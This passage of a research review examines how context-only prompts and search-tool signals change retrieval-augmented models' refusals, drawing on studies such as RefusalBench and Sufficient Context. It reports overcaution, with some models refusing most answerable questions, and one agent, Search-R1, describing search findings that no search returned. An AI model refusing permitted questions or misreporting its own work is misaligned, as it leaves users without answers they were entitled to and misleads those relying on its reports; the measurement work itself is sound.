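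This mistake is easy to make. When researchers remove the facts to create a baseline, the instruction to use only those facts no longer seems to apply, so they naturally remove it too. Canedo suspects that other published evaluations have the same flaw but did not check.

Missing answers in the supplied facts probably made the instruction look more harmful. The facts contained the full answer to only 16 of the 43 questions that needed three or more steps. For "Where is the poet Alexander Pope buried?", the supposedly correct facts were about Alexander von Humboldt, Jenson Button and Alex Salmond. A model that followed the instruction would refuse and score zero, while an unrestricted model could answer from its training.

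The corrected comparison is fair, but almost any useful facts will produce a gain, because a model that may not use its memory scores close to zero without them. The comparison does not show whether a user would get better answers from the facts than from the model's memory. When the models could use their own knowledge in both conditions, they scored 0.545 on the four-step questions without facts and 0.425 with them. Canedo leaves open the question of which gives better answers, because the two prompts still differed and the facts contained the answer to only 4 of the 12 questions.

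### The cost when the facts are correct

Developers mostly want to know how many good answers the strict prompt loses when the search has worked. The loss appears small in the first row of the table, from 0.627 to 0.579. Canedo ran this comparison but did not report it as a result, because the choice of scoring method could reverse it.

The strict prompt required replies to begin with "Answer:", and the scoring program looked for that line. The permissive prompt set no format, so models usually replied in ordinary sentences. When the program found no answer line, it used a backup method to read the free text.

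The difference matters because F1 penalises extra words. If the reference answer is "Paris", the reply "Paris" scores 1. The reply "The capital is Paris" gets 0.5 when scored as a whole, because the program drops "the" and only one of the remaining three words matches.

The backup method recovered answers from 76 replies, all to the permissive prompt. The strict prompt scored 0.045 lower than the permissive one with this method switched on and 0.039 higher with it switched off. Both differences were statistically significant, so testing more questions would not settle which result is right. Canedo says a valid test would need a permissive prompt with the same reply format as the strict one, and a scoring program that people had checked on both kinds of reply.

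The required format can also affect the answers. When Canedo made models list their evidence before answering, the share of citations that matched the supplied facts rose by 0.028 and F1 fell by 0.021. A strict prompt that demands evidence may therefore lower accuracy for a reason unrelated to the source restriction.

One experiment in the same study does bear on false refusals, because it used the strict prompt throughout. Canedo kept the facts that led to the answer and replaced the rest with facts about unrelated subjects. Across four models, F1 changed by only 0.003. If the unrelated facts had made the models refuse questions they could answer, the score should have fallen. The models tested in RGB lost much more accuracy when distractors were added, but those distractors were whole passages about the topic of the question, and the models were older.

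### One added sentence

Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026), in *Search Engines Never Say No*, avoided the format problem by adding one sentence to an otherwise identical prompt. They tested search agents, models that write their own search queries and can search again if the results look poor. Under every prompt, the agent had to end with a line beginning "Final answer:" and write "unknown" there if it could not answer. The added sentence was an instruction to answer "unknown" rather than guess if the search results did not contain supporting evidence.

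The researchers used 257 questions from Natural Questions and 300 from HotpotQA, with a searchable index of 21 million Wikipedia passages. They ran each question once with the full index and once with the passages containing the answer removed, then checked that no passage the agents saw in the second run contained the answer. A right answer in that run must therefore have come from memory or a lucky guess. In the similar test by Zeng and colleagues, a right answer could also have come from a passage that should have been removed but wasn't.

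These are the results on Natural Questions with the answers removed, before and after the researchers added the sentence. The rows do not add up to 100% because some runs ended without an answer.

| Model | Refusals | Wrong answers | Right answers from memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 15.2% → 19.5% | 79.0% → 75.5% | 4.3% → 3.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 21.4% → 33.5% | 69.6% → 59.9% | 5.8% → 5.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.6% → 24.9% | 50.6% → 48.6% | 14.8% → 9.7% |
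| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.8% → 11.3% | 35.0% → 30.0% | 35.0% → 31.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.4% → 21.4% | 52.9% → 50.6% | 41.6% → 22.2% |

The sentence made every model refuse more often, but all of them still answered about two thirds of the questions or more. The models differed greatly in how many right answers they lost. Qwen3-32B's extra refusals mostly replaced wrong answers, because it had few right answers to lose. Opus 5.5's refusal rate rose by 21 points, while its right answers fell by 19.4 points and its wrong answers by only 2.3 points, a drop that could be chance.

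Under the scoring from the worked example, where a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses L, the sentence would improve Opus 5.5's score on these questions only if L were above about 8.4 (19.4 divided by 2.3). The break-even point was about 2.2 on HotpotQA, and about 0.04 for Qwen3-32B on Natural Questions. These figures are rough, partly because the researchers scored answers by matching text, which counts some right answers as wrong. But they suggest that the more a model knows, the more harm the instruction does, unless the user has no use for an answer that no document supports.

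When the index did contain the answer, the sentence did no measurable harm. Accuracy rose slightly in eight of the ten comparisons (five models on two question sets), stayed the same in one and fell in one, from 32% to 30%. Canedo could not make this kind of measurement, but the instruction tested here was milder, and the models followed it only some of the time. A stricter prompt that produced more correct refusals might also produce more false ones.

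### A search tool that reports when it finds nothing

An ordinary search tool returns its best matches even when none is useful. Chandradevan and colleagues therefore tried changing the tool's output instead of the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives the model. When the index lacked the answer, the tool withheld its passages and returned a message such as "No reliable results were found for this query." A longer version added an instruction to try a different query or answer "unknown" if the search results could not answer the question.

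In the main test, the researchers controlled the signal themselves, so it appeared for every unanswerable question and no answerable ones. The refusal rates on Natural Questions were as follows.

| Model | Ordinary search | Sentence in system prompt | Tool reports a miss | Tool also adds the directive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 15.2% | 19.5% | 90.7% | 94.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 21.4% | 33.5% | 99.6% | 100.0% |
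| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.6% | 24.9% | 34.2% | 69.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.8% | 11.3% | 1.6% | 6.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.4% | 21.4% | 2.7% | 5.4% |

The message worked far better than the sentence in the system prompt for the two Qwen models and Haiku. On average across these models and both question sets, refusals rose from 24.4% to 83.7% and wrong answers fell from 64.5% to 10.5%. The directive had the largest effect on Haiku, doubling its refusals on Natural Questions.

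Most of the improvement seems to come from removing the passages. When the tool returned an empty list and no explanation, the same three models still refused 79.4% of the time. When it returned the usual passages with a warning that they might be irrelevant, they refused only 29.2% of the time. With ordinary search, 65% of the wrong answers copied words from an irrelevant passage, and removing the passages left the models with less to copy.

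Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 kept answering from memory. Opus 5.5 was right slightly more often after the tool reported a miss (46.3%) than with ordinary search (41.6%). Answering from memory didn't break any rule, because the base prompt required "unknown" only when the model could not answer, and the failed-search message didn't include any instruction about using prior knowledge.

The experiment does not isolate the effect of a directive's position. Some models in the table seem to follow directives in the tool's output and others those in the system prompt, but the two directives also differed in wording. The system prompt said the model "must" answer "unknown", while the tool's directive offered this as one of two options. In addition, the passages were removed only when the directive came from the tool.

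A seventh agent, Search-R1, almost never refused. The sixth, Claude Sonnet 4.6, also changed little on Natural Questions. Search-R1's developers had trained it with rewards for answers that matched the reference, so it got no reward for answering "unknown". After the tool reported a miss, Search-R1 searched more and then usually gave a wrong answer. In 72% of those wrong runs, its reasoning described a finding that no search had returned. For example, after four failed searches in a row, it wrote "I found out that the father of Laertes is Polonius."

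The perfect signal could not affect accuracy on answerable questions because it never appeared there. A real search tool has to detect its own failures, and it will sometimes withhold good passages. The researchers tested a simple detector based on search scores, which they tuned to raise false alarms on at most 5% of answerable questions in a separate calibration set. With Qwen3-8B, it caught only 16% of the unanswerable questions from Natural Questions and 37% of those from HotpotQA. The model's refusal rate rose to only 25.7% on both sets, compared with 90.7% and 97.3% with the perfect signal.

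A stricter detector used a language model to judge each passage. Qwen3-8B then refused 53.7% and 57.0% of the unanswerable questions, but the tool also withheld its results at least once on 28.4% and 34.3% of the answerable ones. This lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy by only about one point, but Haiku's accuracy on HotpotQA fell from 54.0% to 45.3%. The strict detector produced the false refusals that the sentence in the system prompt had avoided.

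### Changing the whole prompt

Two other studies replaced most of the prompt, so they can show that prompts matter but not which words made the difference. *Towards Robust Retrieval-Augmented Generation Based on Knowledge Graph* (Amamou, Gagnon and colleagues, 2026) reran RGB's tests with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini. It used GraphRAG, which turns documents into a network of entities and relations and gives the model that network and summaries of it. The study compared five set-ups.

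| Set-up | Form of the documents | Prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Original text | RGB's prompt |
| Graph with RGB's prompt | Graph | RGB's prompt, adapted |
| Graph with default prompt | Graph | GraphRAG's own prompt |
| Graph, documents only | Graph | New prompt focused on the documents |
| Graph, documents and memory | Graph | New prompt that also allows the model's own knowledge |

According to the paper, the four graph set-ups differ only in the prompt. The baseline differs from them in both the prompt and the form of the documents, so a difference in results between it and any of the four could come from either change or both.

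When the documents lacked the answer, GPT-4o-mini refused 12.66% of the time with GraphRAG's default prompt and 42.66% with the documents-only prompt. Both are graph set-ups, so this 30-point difference should come from the prompt, though some of it may come from the scoring. Amamou and colleagues adopted RGB's measures, which count refusals by exact wording and so would favor prompts that dictate the refusal sentence.

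A refusal clause was not enough to produce the higher rate. RGB's prompt and the documents-only prompt specify almost the same refusal sentence, but in the graph set-ups only the documents-only prompt beat the baseline. The documents-only prompt omits RGB's instruction to correct factual errors, an instruction that invites the model to use its memory, and adds steps for finding relevant information and ignoring the rest. Either change could explain the improvement. The questions did stay the same, unlike in Miao and colleagues' comparison of evidence rules.

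The documents-only prompt barely changed accuracy on questions that required facts from several documents. With no distractors, GPT-4o-mini got 87.87% right with that prompt and 86.86% with the default one. When distractors made up 40% of the documents, the scores were 81% and 82%, respectively. However, the researchers say they customised the prompts for each of RGB's tests, so a developer using one prompt for everything might not do as well.

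When the documents contained false answers, GPT-4o-mini never gave the true answer under the documents-only prompt, but gave it 35.35% of the time when the prompt also allowed it to use its own knowledge. The zero, like Canedo's 0.035, is the result to expect when a model follows a strict source restriction.

Zhang and Ma (2026), in *MEMARENA*, found that the prompt had a large effect when they checked their own results. Their benchmark tests assistants that answer questions about their owner's past conversations. One part mixes questions about things people said with questions about things they never said, such as the cost of a medical appointment when nobody mentioned a cost. A model scores by answering the first kind correctly and refusing to answer the second.

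In the main test, models did badly on this part when a search step selected the conversations. Zhang and Ma then gave the models the same conversations in a different prompt. The original prompt gave them in JSON, a structured data format, under a system prompt that included policy rules. The new prompt used plain text and left those rules out.

| Model | JSON and policy rules | Plain text | Plain text, no search step |
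|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 17.1% | 59.2% | 58.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 36.5% | 62.7% | 58.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 38.8% | 68.0% | 56.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 47.8% | 69.4% | 58.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 52.5% | 70.8% | 58.8% |

All five models improved by 18 to 42 points. On fill-in-the-blank questions, the same switch changed scores by at most 5.4 points, so the original prompt mainly affected the decision to answer or refuse. Zhang and Ma kept the original prompt for their main results because they regard JSON as the usual practice in working systems. Someone who read only those results could easily blame the search step for a problem the prompt caused.

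The study can't show whether the JSON or the policy rules lowered the scores. The scores also combine correct refusals with correct answers. Without a search step, three Qwen models of very different sizes all scored exactly 58.8%, which is what they would score if they refused every question and 58.8% of the questions had a false premise. If so, Qwen3-0.6B's recovery to 59.2% may mean that it went from answering too many questions to refusing nearly all of them. The larger models' scores of around 70% are better evidence that they could tell which questions had a false premise.

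### Examples and earlier turns

Some developers add worked examples to the prompt to show the model when to refuse. *When Silence Is Golden* (2026) compared four such prompts on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a very small model, using questions about dates and periods. The paper's "negative examples", which apparently show questions with no answer, made the model refuse more often, both when it should have refused and when it should have answered. Positive examples also prompted some refusals. The examples seem to have made the model more cautious without making it better at judging which questions the text answered. A larger model might learn more from them.

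Earlier statements by the model or the user can matter as much as the instruction. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) tested this by adding a claim about the answer before the model replied. When the evidence was neutral and the claim appeared as a confident earlier statement by the assistant, Gemma's refusal rate was 31.9 points lower than with no claim, and that of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss was 6.7 points lower.

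When a user insisted on the claim, gpt-oss refused 41.3 points more often and Qwen3.5 21.1 points more often. Gemma's refusal rate hardly changed, and Nemotron almost never refused, whatever the experimenters added. The insistent user also asked the model to confirm the claim, and the scoring counted "I can't confirm that" as a refusal, so the increases may not mean that pressure makes models more careful. The paper acknowledges that its design cannot separate the effect of the pressure from that of the request.

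The Gemma result is the more worrying one for a chatbot that holds long conversations, because a model that has already given an unsupported answer may be less likely to refuse when the customer asks again.

Canedo found that the order of the supplied facts had almost no effect. Grouping the facts that led to the answer, instead of scattering them, changed F1 by 0.006. Telling models to think step by step lowered scores by 0.020 to 0.043 on questions that needed two or more facts.

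### Stable averages and changing answers

All of these experiments compare averages, which can hide changes to individual answers. Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026), in *Rethinking Hallucinations*, gave 16 models multiple-choice questions in several equivalent forms, for example with the options reordered. On Med-HALT, a set of medical questions, accuracy barely changed between forms. Pythia-12B, an older open model, scored 28.18% on average with a spread of 0.39 points, yet it changed its answer to 50.07% of the questions at least once.

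A question counts toward that share if any two versions of the prompt produce different answers, so the share can only grow as researchers try more versions. Pythia also got most of the questions wrong, so many of its answers were probably guesses, which change easily. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, its accuracy was even lower, but it changed its answers to only 19.58% of questions because it tended to repeat the same mistakes.

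Ganesh and colleagues did not test refusals. If refusals behave in the same way, two versions of a context-only instruction could have the same refusal rate but refuse different customers' questions. A developer can check for this by comparing which questions each version refuses.

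## Refusals of questions the documents do answer

When Chandradevan and colleagues told search agents to answer "unknown" if they lacked evidence, accuracy on answerable questions barely changed. But accuracy doesn't distinguish false refusals from wrong answers. To count false refusals directly, researchers can start with a question that a passage answers, alter the question or the passage, and count refusals in the cases where the passage still contains the answer.

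### How RefusalBench alters a question

Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *RefusalBench*, started with 100 questions from Natural Questions, each with one Wikipedia passage. They chose only questions that all the leading models in their study had answered correctly. A second set began with 100 questions from GaRAGe, each with ten passages, at most five of them relevant.

They then wrote a catalogue of 176 ways to alter a question or passage, covering six kinds of defect.

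| Defect | Example |
|---|---|
| Ambiguity | The question asks what "the bat" weighs, and the passage mentions a baseball bat and a flying bat |
| Contradiction | The passage gives a company's revenue as both $10 million and $12 million |
| Missing information | The question asks who runs a company, and the passage describes only its products |
| False premise | The question asks why a company's Mars division failed, and the company has no such division |
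| Wrong level of detail | The question asks for the average salary, and the passage gives two salaries out of fifty |
| Opinion or prediction | The question asks whether a stock is a good investment, and the passage gives only its price |

Each kind of defect comes in three intensities. The model should still answer at low intensity, where the flaw is minor, and refuse at medium and high intensity.

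Four models (GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and Amazon's Nova Pro) wrote the altered versions. Each model then checked every version, and Muhamed and colleagues kept only those that all four approved. This produced 1,600 test questions with one passage and 1,506 with ten.

The prompt strictly limits the model to the supplied context ("You must not use any external knowledge or prior training"), but it allows common-sense inference and basic arithmetic on what the passages contain, which most templates neither allow nor forbid. If a faithful answer is impossible, the model must reply with only a code for the reason. Each kind of defect has its own code, and one more code covers anything else.

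### One passage at three intensities

Suppose a passage reads "In March 2022, Apex acquired PayLine, a fintech rival", and the question is "Who did Apex acquire?" One low-intensity alteration deletes the month from a date and keeps the year. The passage still names PayLine, so declining to answer would be a false refusal.

At medium intensity the text leaves out the name, as in the catalogue's example, "In 2022, Apex acquired a fintech rival." The model should reply with the code for missing information. Naming a company from memory counts as a missed refusal, even if the name is right.

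The high-intensity version is "Apex announced a strategic acquisition in Q4", which says nothing at all about the company that Apex bought.

Every model refused more often as the intensity rose. The largest jump, 47 percentage points on average, came between low and medium intensity, where the right response changes from answering to refusing. The models were therefore responding to the loss of the answer, but many also refused a large share of the low-intensity questions.

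### The trade-off between false and missed refusals

These are the error rates with one passage. The last column adds the two rates together.

| Model | False refusals | Missed refusals | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 62.8% | 4.3% | 67.1 |
| Claude models | 32% to 42% | about 11% | 43 to 53 |
| o4-mini | 17.8% | 21.5% | 39.3 |

GPT-4o answered very few of the questions it should have refused, but it also refused more than 60% of the questions it should have answered. Across models, the two error rates had a correlation of −0.78, so models that wrongly answered less often usually wrongly refused more often. Muhamed and colleagues conclude that current models are either too cautious or too permissive.

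If a model refuses more readily without getting better at telling answerable questions from unanswerable ones, it will miss fewer refusals and make more false ones. A model that is better at telling them apart could reduce both errors at once, and the models in the table differ in this ability as well as in how readily they refuse. A model that refused at random would have error rates that add up to 100%, whatever share of questions it refused. GPT-4o's rates add up to 67% and o4-mini's to 39%, so o4-mini was better at separating the questions as well as less cautious.

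The better model for a developer depends on how often the search finds documents that answer the question. Suppose, as in the worked example, that the documents answer 70 of every 100 questions, and that a model is right whenever it answers one of those 70. At the rates in the table, GPT-4o would give about 31 fewer right answers than o4-mini and 5 fewer wrong ones. GPT-4o would be the better choice only if a wrong answer did more than about six times as much harm as a right one did good. If the documents answered 90 of every 100 questions, the threshold would rise to about 24 times.

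These break-even points are probably too high for ordinary use. Every answerable question in RefusalBench has a small defect, and the models had answered all the original versions correctly, so a model would probably falsely refuse fewer questions without defects.

The models' stated confidence was a poor guide to whether they were right, so letting them refuse according to it may not improve the trade-off. In a version of the test where they had to state a confidence level, they chose the highest level for at least 73% of their replies. Claude 4 Sonnet was right in 68.5% of those replies, and GPT-4.1 in only 40.6%.

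### Detecting a defect and naming it

RefusalBench's main score for refusals, refusal accuracy, is the share of unanswerable questions that a model refuses with the correct code for the reason. Claude 4 Sonnet had the highest score with one passage, 73.0%. It refused about another 16% of the questions but gave the wrong reason, so it refused about 89% in total.

The gap was much wider for GPT-4o, which refused 95.7% of the unanswerable questions but chose the correct code for only 54.1% of its refusals. Multiplying these rates gives a refusal accuracy of about 52%.

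A model only has to notice that the passage does not support an answer to detect a defect, but to name the defect it has to choose between overlapping categories. For example, when a passage gives only two of fifty salaries, "missing information" is a reasonable description, but the expected code is the one for the wrong level of detail. No model scored above 31.1% on that category with one passage. At medium intensity, Claude 4 Sonnet labelled half of these cases as missing information.

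Models defaulted to the missing-information code. GPT-4o scored 98.2% on questions where information was missing and below 52% on every other kind. A model that gave this code for every unanswerable question would detect every defect but score zero on five of the six kinds.

Naming the defect is useful if the company's software acts on it, for example by asking the customer which bat they meant or telling staff that two price lists conflict. But most context-only templates have a single refusal sentence for all cases. For a developer using one of those templates, refusal accuracy understates how well a model follows instructions.

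### From one passage to ten

Refusal accuracy was much lower on the questions with ten passages. Claude 4 Sonnet fell from 73.0% to 36.1%, and the best model, DeepSeek-R1, reached only 47.4%.

For Claude 4 Sonnet, most of the fall came from failing to refuse. The paper's other figures imply that it answered nearly half of the questions it should have refused, up from about 11% with one passage. GPT-4o instead refused too often. It refused about 94% of the unanswerable questions, although its refusal accuracy was 39.9%. It answered only 49 of the roughly 450 answerable ones, a false-refusal rate of close to 90%. Nova Premier, another Amazon model, answered 357 of the answerable questions, but it also answered 53.7% of those it should have refused.

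Extra passages may not be the only cause of these changes. The questions with ten passages also come from a different dataset and need longer answers. Their prompt differs too, telling the model to examine the question and passages for "linguistic problems" before answering and not to ignore any it finds. That instruction could easily make a cautious model refuse more. To isolate the effect of the extra passages, researchers would have to add them to the same questions under the same prompt.

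### Reasoning, size and preference training

Extra reasoning made almost no difference to refusal accuracy when Muhamed and colleagues gave Claude 4 Sonnet up to 4,096 tokens to think before replying. The largest gain was 0.91 percentage points, at 1,024 tokens, well within the margin of error. Answer accuracy fell from 57.7% to 56.1% at the longest setting. Reasoning models mostly did refuse more often in EnterpriseRAG, but their developers had trained them separately from the standard versions, so how a developer trains a model to reason may matter more than how long the model reasons about a given question.

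Larger models did not always do better. Refusal accuracy more than tripled from the 8-billion to the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, while answer accuracy fell slightly. The larger model may simply have been more cautious. In Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 family, refusal accuracy stayed below 17% at every size.

Preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse replies, raised the refusal accuracy of the open OLMo 2 models at every size. Refusal accuracy rose most at 7 billion parameters, the only size where answer accuracy did not also improve.

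### Doubtful answer keys

Models wrote and checked the RefusalBench questions, so its scores depend on the models' judgement. One human expert reviewed a sample of 180 questions from each set and passed 93.1% in the single-passage set and 88.3% in the ten-passage set. Because there was only one reviewer, it is unknown how often another expert would have disagreed.

The four checking models often disagreed. Agreement between pairs of them averaged 0.19 on the single-passage questions, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Nova Pro approved all the single-passage questions it had written. Requiring unanimous approval limits the damage from one lenient checker, but as Muhamed and colleagues acknowledge, it can't catch a mistake all four share.

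Some of the catalogue's examples contain mistakes. One high-intensity example pairs the question "Who manned the boats?" with the passage "The old man the boats." The answer key calls for a refusal because of ambiguity. But the sentence has only one grammatical reading, in which "man" is a verb and old people crew the boats, so the passage answers the question. Three models and a human expert approved this example. A model that answered correctly would lose a point for not refusing.

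Other examples could inflate the false-refusal rate. One low-intensity question is about the population of "the Big Apple, the capital of Brazil". The passage gives New York's population and identifies Brasília as the capital of Brazil. The expected answer is 8.5 million, but the prompt provides a refusal code for questions whose premise the passage contradicts. A model could reasonably interpret the prompt as calling for that code, and the test would count its response as a false refusal. Some of GPT-4o's 62.8% may come from such cases, but the examples do not show how many of the actual test questions have this problem.

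Synthetic defects also tend to be tidier than real ones. RefusalBench, for example, inserts contradictory revenue figures into a passage. In a company's files, such figures might come from undated reports that define revenue differently, and nobody would have recorded whether a question about revenue could still be answered. Muhamed and colleagues raise a similar concern about messy or implicitly contradictory sources.

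### When the model already knows the answer

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?*, define a false refusal differently, by whether the model knows the answer, whatever the documents contain. They asked a model each question many times without documents. If it answered correctly often enough, they classed the question as one it should answer, and otherwise as one it should refuse.

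They then supplied different mixes of documents, including ten irrelevant ones, one helpful and nine irrelevant, five of each, and one helpful and nineteen irrelevant. The irrelevant documents were distractors taken from high-ranking search results, not random text. The models were Qwen2.5-7B for Chinese questions and Llama-3.1-8B for English ones.

Detailed results for Qwen fit a test of 300 questions, 152 of which the model knew. These are its replies to those 152.

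| Documents supplied | Right | Wrong | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 119 | 33 | 0 |
| Ten irrelevant | 22 | 76 | 54 |
| One helpful, nine irrelevant | 150 | 2 | 0 |

With ten irrelevant documents, Qwen refused 54 questions it could have answered, which Zhou and colleagues call over-refusal. The irrelevant documents did more harm by raising the number of wrong answers from 33 to 76.

One helpful document was enough to remove the refusals, even among nine distractors. RGB left open how much of the accuracy lost to distractors came from false refusals. For this model, at least, false refusals seem to account for very little of that loss.

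Whether the 54 refusals were errors depends on the instruction. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, the question is when the 2022 Winter Olympics ended. The model has learned the date, 20 February, but the document is about a new bobsleigh event, and the model replies "I don't know". They count this as an error, but under a context-only instruction it is the correct reply, because the document does not contain the date. It would be an error only under a more lenient prompt, like OpenAI's second version.

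When every document was irrelevant, Qwen refused only 109 of the 300 questions, though the strict standard required it to refuse them all. The lenient standard required it to refuse only the questions it could not answer without the documents. It refused 37% of those, but also 36% of the questions it could answer, so its refusals were almost unrelated to whether it could answer.

### What refusal training did to these results

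Zhou and colleagues next trained Qwen in several ways. One method, R-tuning, uses no documents. It finds questions that a model gets wrong and trains the model to reply "I don't know" to them. Other methods put documents in the prompt. In one, the documents were all irrelevant, and the target reply was the right answer for questions the model could already answer and "I don't know" for the rest. In another, the documents were all helpful, and the target was always the right answer.

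| Training | Known questions refused, ten irrelevant documents | All questions refused, ten irrelevant documents | All questions refused, one helpful document |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.5% | 36.3% | 0% |
| R-tuning | 67.8% | 71.7% | 7.0% |
| With irrelevant documents | 27.0% | 42.3% | 23.0% |
| With helpful documents | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The first column shows the study's own measure of over-refusal, which is ideally zero. R-tuning nearly doubled this measure, and training with irrelevant documents reduced it. The paper reports these as its main findings about training.

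The other two columns apply the context-only standard. The ideal is 100% in the second and 0% in the third. R-tuning looks much better by this standard, since it doubled the correct refusals and added false refusals on 7% of the questions that a document answered. Training with irrelevant documents added only a few correct refusals, and the model refused 23% of the questions that a document answered. Zhou and colleagues explain that the trained models tended to refuse questions they could not answer from memory and to ignore the helpful document. That would be a serious failing in a company chatbot, whose documents mostly contain things the model could not know from training. Training only with helpful documents left the model unable to refuse.

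A team that wants strict grounding could therefore choose the wrong training method if it relied on the study's over-refusal rate. The results come from one model with 7 billion parameters, so other models may respond differently to the same training.

The study also proposes a remedy for over-refusal. The system measures how uncertain the model is with and without the documents, then uses the difference to choose whether to rely on the documents, answer from memory or decline. With ten irrelevant documents, the model trained on irrelevant documents had an over-refusal rate of 17.6% with this method, compared with 46.2% with a simple cut-off on uncertainty. Overall accuracy, which counts both right answers and refusals of unknown questions, rose from 67.3% to 72.9%. The method depends on letting the model answer from memory, which a context-only instruction forbids.

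### Counting false refusals in 2026

The RefusalBench results date from June and July 2025, and developers have since replaced its leading models. Newer studies measure false refusals in other ways, and how they define a false refusal affects what they can detect.

*Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* tests three small models on the same questions with supporting passages and with passages that lack the answer. Its measure, False Abstention Cost, covers only questions that a model answers correctly when all five passages support the answer, so it does not count refusals of questions that the model would have got wrong anyway.

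However, the study uses the prompt with the refusal clause to decide which questions qualify. If the clause makes a model decline a question despite five supporting passages, the study excludes that question. With all five passages, the measured number of false refusals caused by the clause is therefore zero by definition. The measure can detect them only in the study's other answerable condition, in which distractors replace two of the supporting passages.

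*REMem* (2026) compares systems that answer questions about long past conversations, including some questions that the conversations do not answer. Graphiti, one of these systems, refused 954 questions, and 38.9% of those refusals were correct. The paper's own system, REMem, refused 344, and 73.3% of those refusals were correct. Graphiti therefore made about 119 more correct refusals than REMem, but also about 490 more incorrect ones.

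Some of those false refusals may not have been caused by the model. The test labels a question as answerable if the full conversation contains the answer, even when the system failed to retrieve it. The count also includes cases in which a system produced no answer at all.

A similar problem affects agents that search several times. *HopRefusalBench* (2026) tests them on defective questions that require a chain of facts. It counts a request for clarification or a suitably qualified reply as a refusal, whereas RefusalBench requires a code. It found that agents with fewer invented answers had often used up their allowed searches and were no better at recognising that they should refuse. A developer who tracked only wrong answers could mistake running out of searches for better judgement about when to refuse.

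Chandradevan and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, the newest models with relevant results. The models showed no sign of false refusals on the scale of GPT-4o's, but they also answered most of the questions they should have refused. The passages in this test had no planted defects.

The same trade-off applies to search tools that withhold poor results. All the detectors that Chandradevan and colleagues tried fell on the same curve relating signal quality to benefit. They advise developers to decide in advance how many false refusals they will accept, since that number limits how many failed searches a detector can catch. They argue that, for models that obey the tool, the way to improve the trade-off is to build a better detector.

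## Questions the documents answer only in part

Most tests of refusals sort questions into those a model should answer and those it should refuse, and the usual context-only instruction does the same. Neither a complete answer nor a refusal fits when the documents contain only some of what the user asked for. A refusal withholds information that the search found, while a complete answer requires information from outside the documents.

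### Parts, inferences and precision

Suppose a student asks a university's chatbot whether her overseas degree qualifies her for a master's course, what English test score she needs, and whether her grade average of 70% is high enough. If the documents cover the degree and the test score but not the grades, the model can answer the first two parts and leave the third unanswered.

Some answers require an inference. One document might state that the course requires an upper second-class degree, and another that the university treats 65% from the student's college as equivalent. Together they show that her average of 70% is enough, though neither mentions that figure. If the search finds only one of them, the model lacks the information to answer this part of the question.

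Documents can also be less precise than the question. If a page gives 6.5 as the English score for most courses, the student still doesn't know the score for her course. The model can usefully report the figure, as long as it keeps the word "most".

### One question, three replies

Suppose the documents state that the student's degree qualifies and that she needs a score of 6.5, but do not mention grades.

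| Reply | Text |
|---|---|
| Full refusal | "I could not find the answer in the documents." |
| Partial answer | "Your degree qualifies, and you need an English score of 6.5. The documents do not give a minimum grade average." |
| Gap filled from memory | "Your degree qualifies, you need an English score of 6.5, and a 70% average is enough." |

If each part is scored as in the earlier worked example, where a wrong answer loses L points, the full refusal scores 0 and the partial answer scores 2. The reply that fills the gap scores 3 if 70% is enough and 2 − L if it is not. The partial answer therefore always scores higher than the full refusal. Filling the gap is better still only if the model's memory is reliable enough to pass the break-even rule.

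But the student can't tell that the statement about grades came from memory, and the two correct statements beside it may make it more convincing.

### The definition of sufficient context

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines a context as sufficient if and only if there is a plausible answer to the question given the information in it. Any other context is insufficient, including one that is incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory. By this definition, the student's documents are insufficient, just as documents on an unrelated subject would be.

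An answer is plausible if it is the right kind of answer, such as a place when the question asks where someone was born, even if it is false. Last year's price list is therefore sufficient context for a question about a fee, even if the fee has changed. This lets a system apply the definition of sufficient context without knowing the correct answer.

The definition allows inferences, but the context has to supply the connections. "Bob's mother was born in New York" does not establish where Bob was born, but it would if the context added that his mother is Alice and that all of Alice's children were born in New York. The model may use everyday knowledge to interpret the text. "Ali lives in Paris" does not establish which country he lives in, since there is a Paris in Texas, but a train journey from Paris to Marseille establishes that the city is in France.

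Joren and colleagues automated the labelling with Gemini 1.5 Pro, given instructions and one example. On 115 difficult cases that people had labelled, it was right 93% of the time, compared with 87% without the example. Checking whether the context contained the known correct answer was right 81% of the time, but that check requires the correct answer, which a working system does not have. The 93% reflects only eight mistakes, so the true accuracy could be several points higher or lower.

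### How models answered with and without sufficient context

The researchers then ran five models on the human-labelled cases. About 55% of the cases had sufficient context.

| Model | Sufficient: right | Sufficient: wrong | Sufficient: declined | Insufficient: right | Insufficient: wrong | Insufficient: declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84.1% | 14.3% | 1.6% | 9.6% | 40.4% | 50.0% |
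| GPT-4o | 82.5% | 12.7% | 4.8% | 23.1% | 15.4% | 61.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.7% | 3.2% | 11.1% | 9.6% | 36.5% | 53.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 77.8% | 17.5% | 4.8% | 7.7% | 19.2% | 73.1% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 71.4% | 25.4% | 3.2% | 9.6% | 34.6% | 55.8% |

Even with sufficient context, the models failed to answer 14% to 29% of the questions correctly, so better search alone would not remove all errors. With insufficient context, each model declined to answer at least half of the questions.

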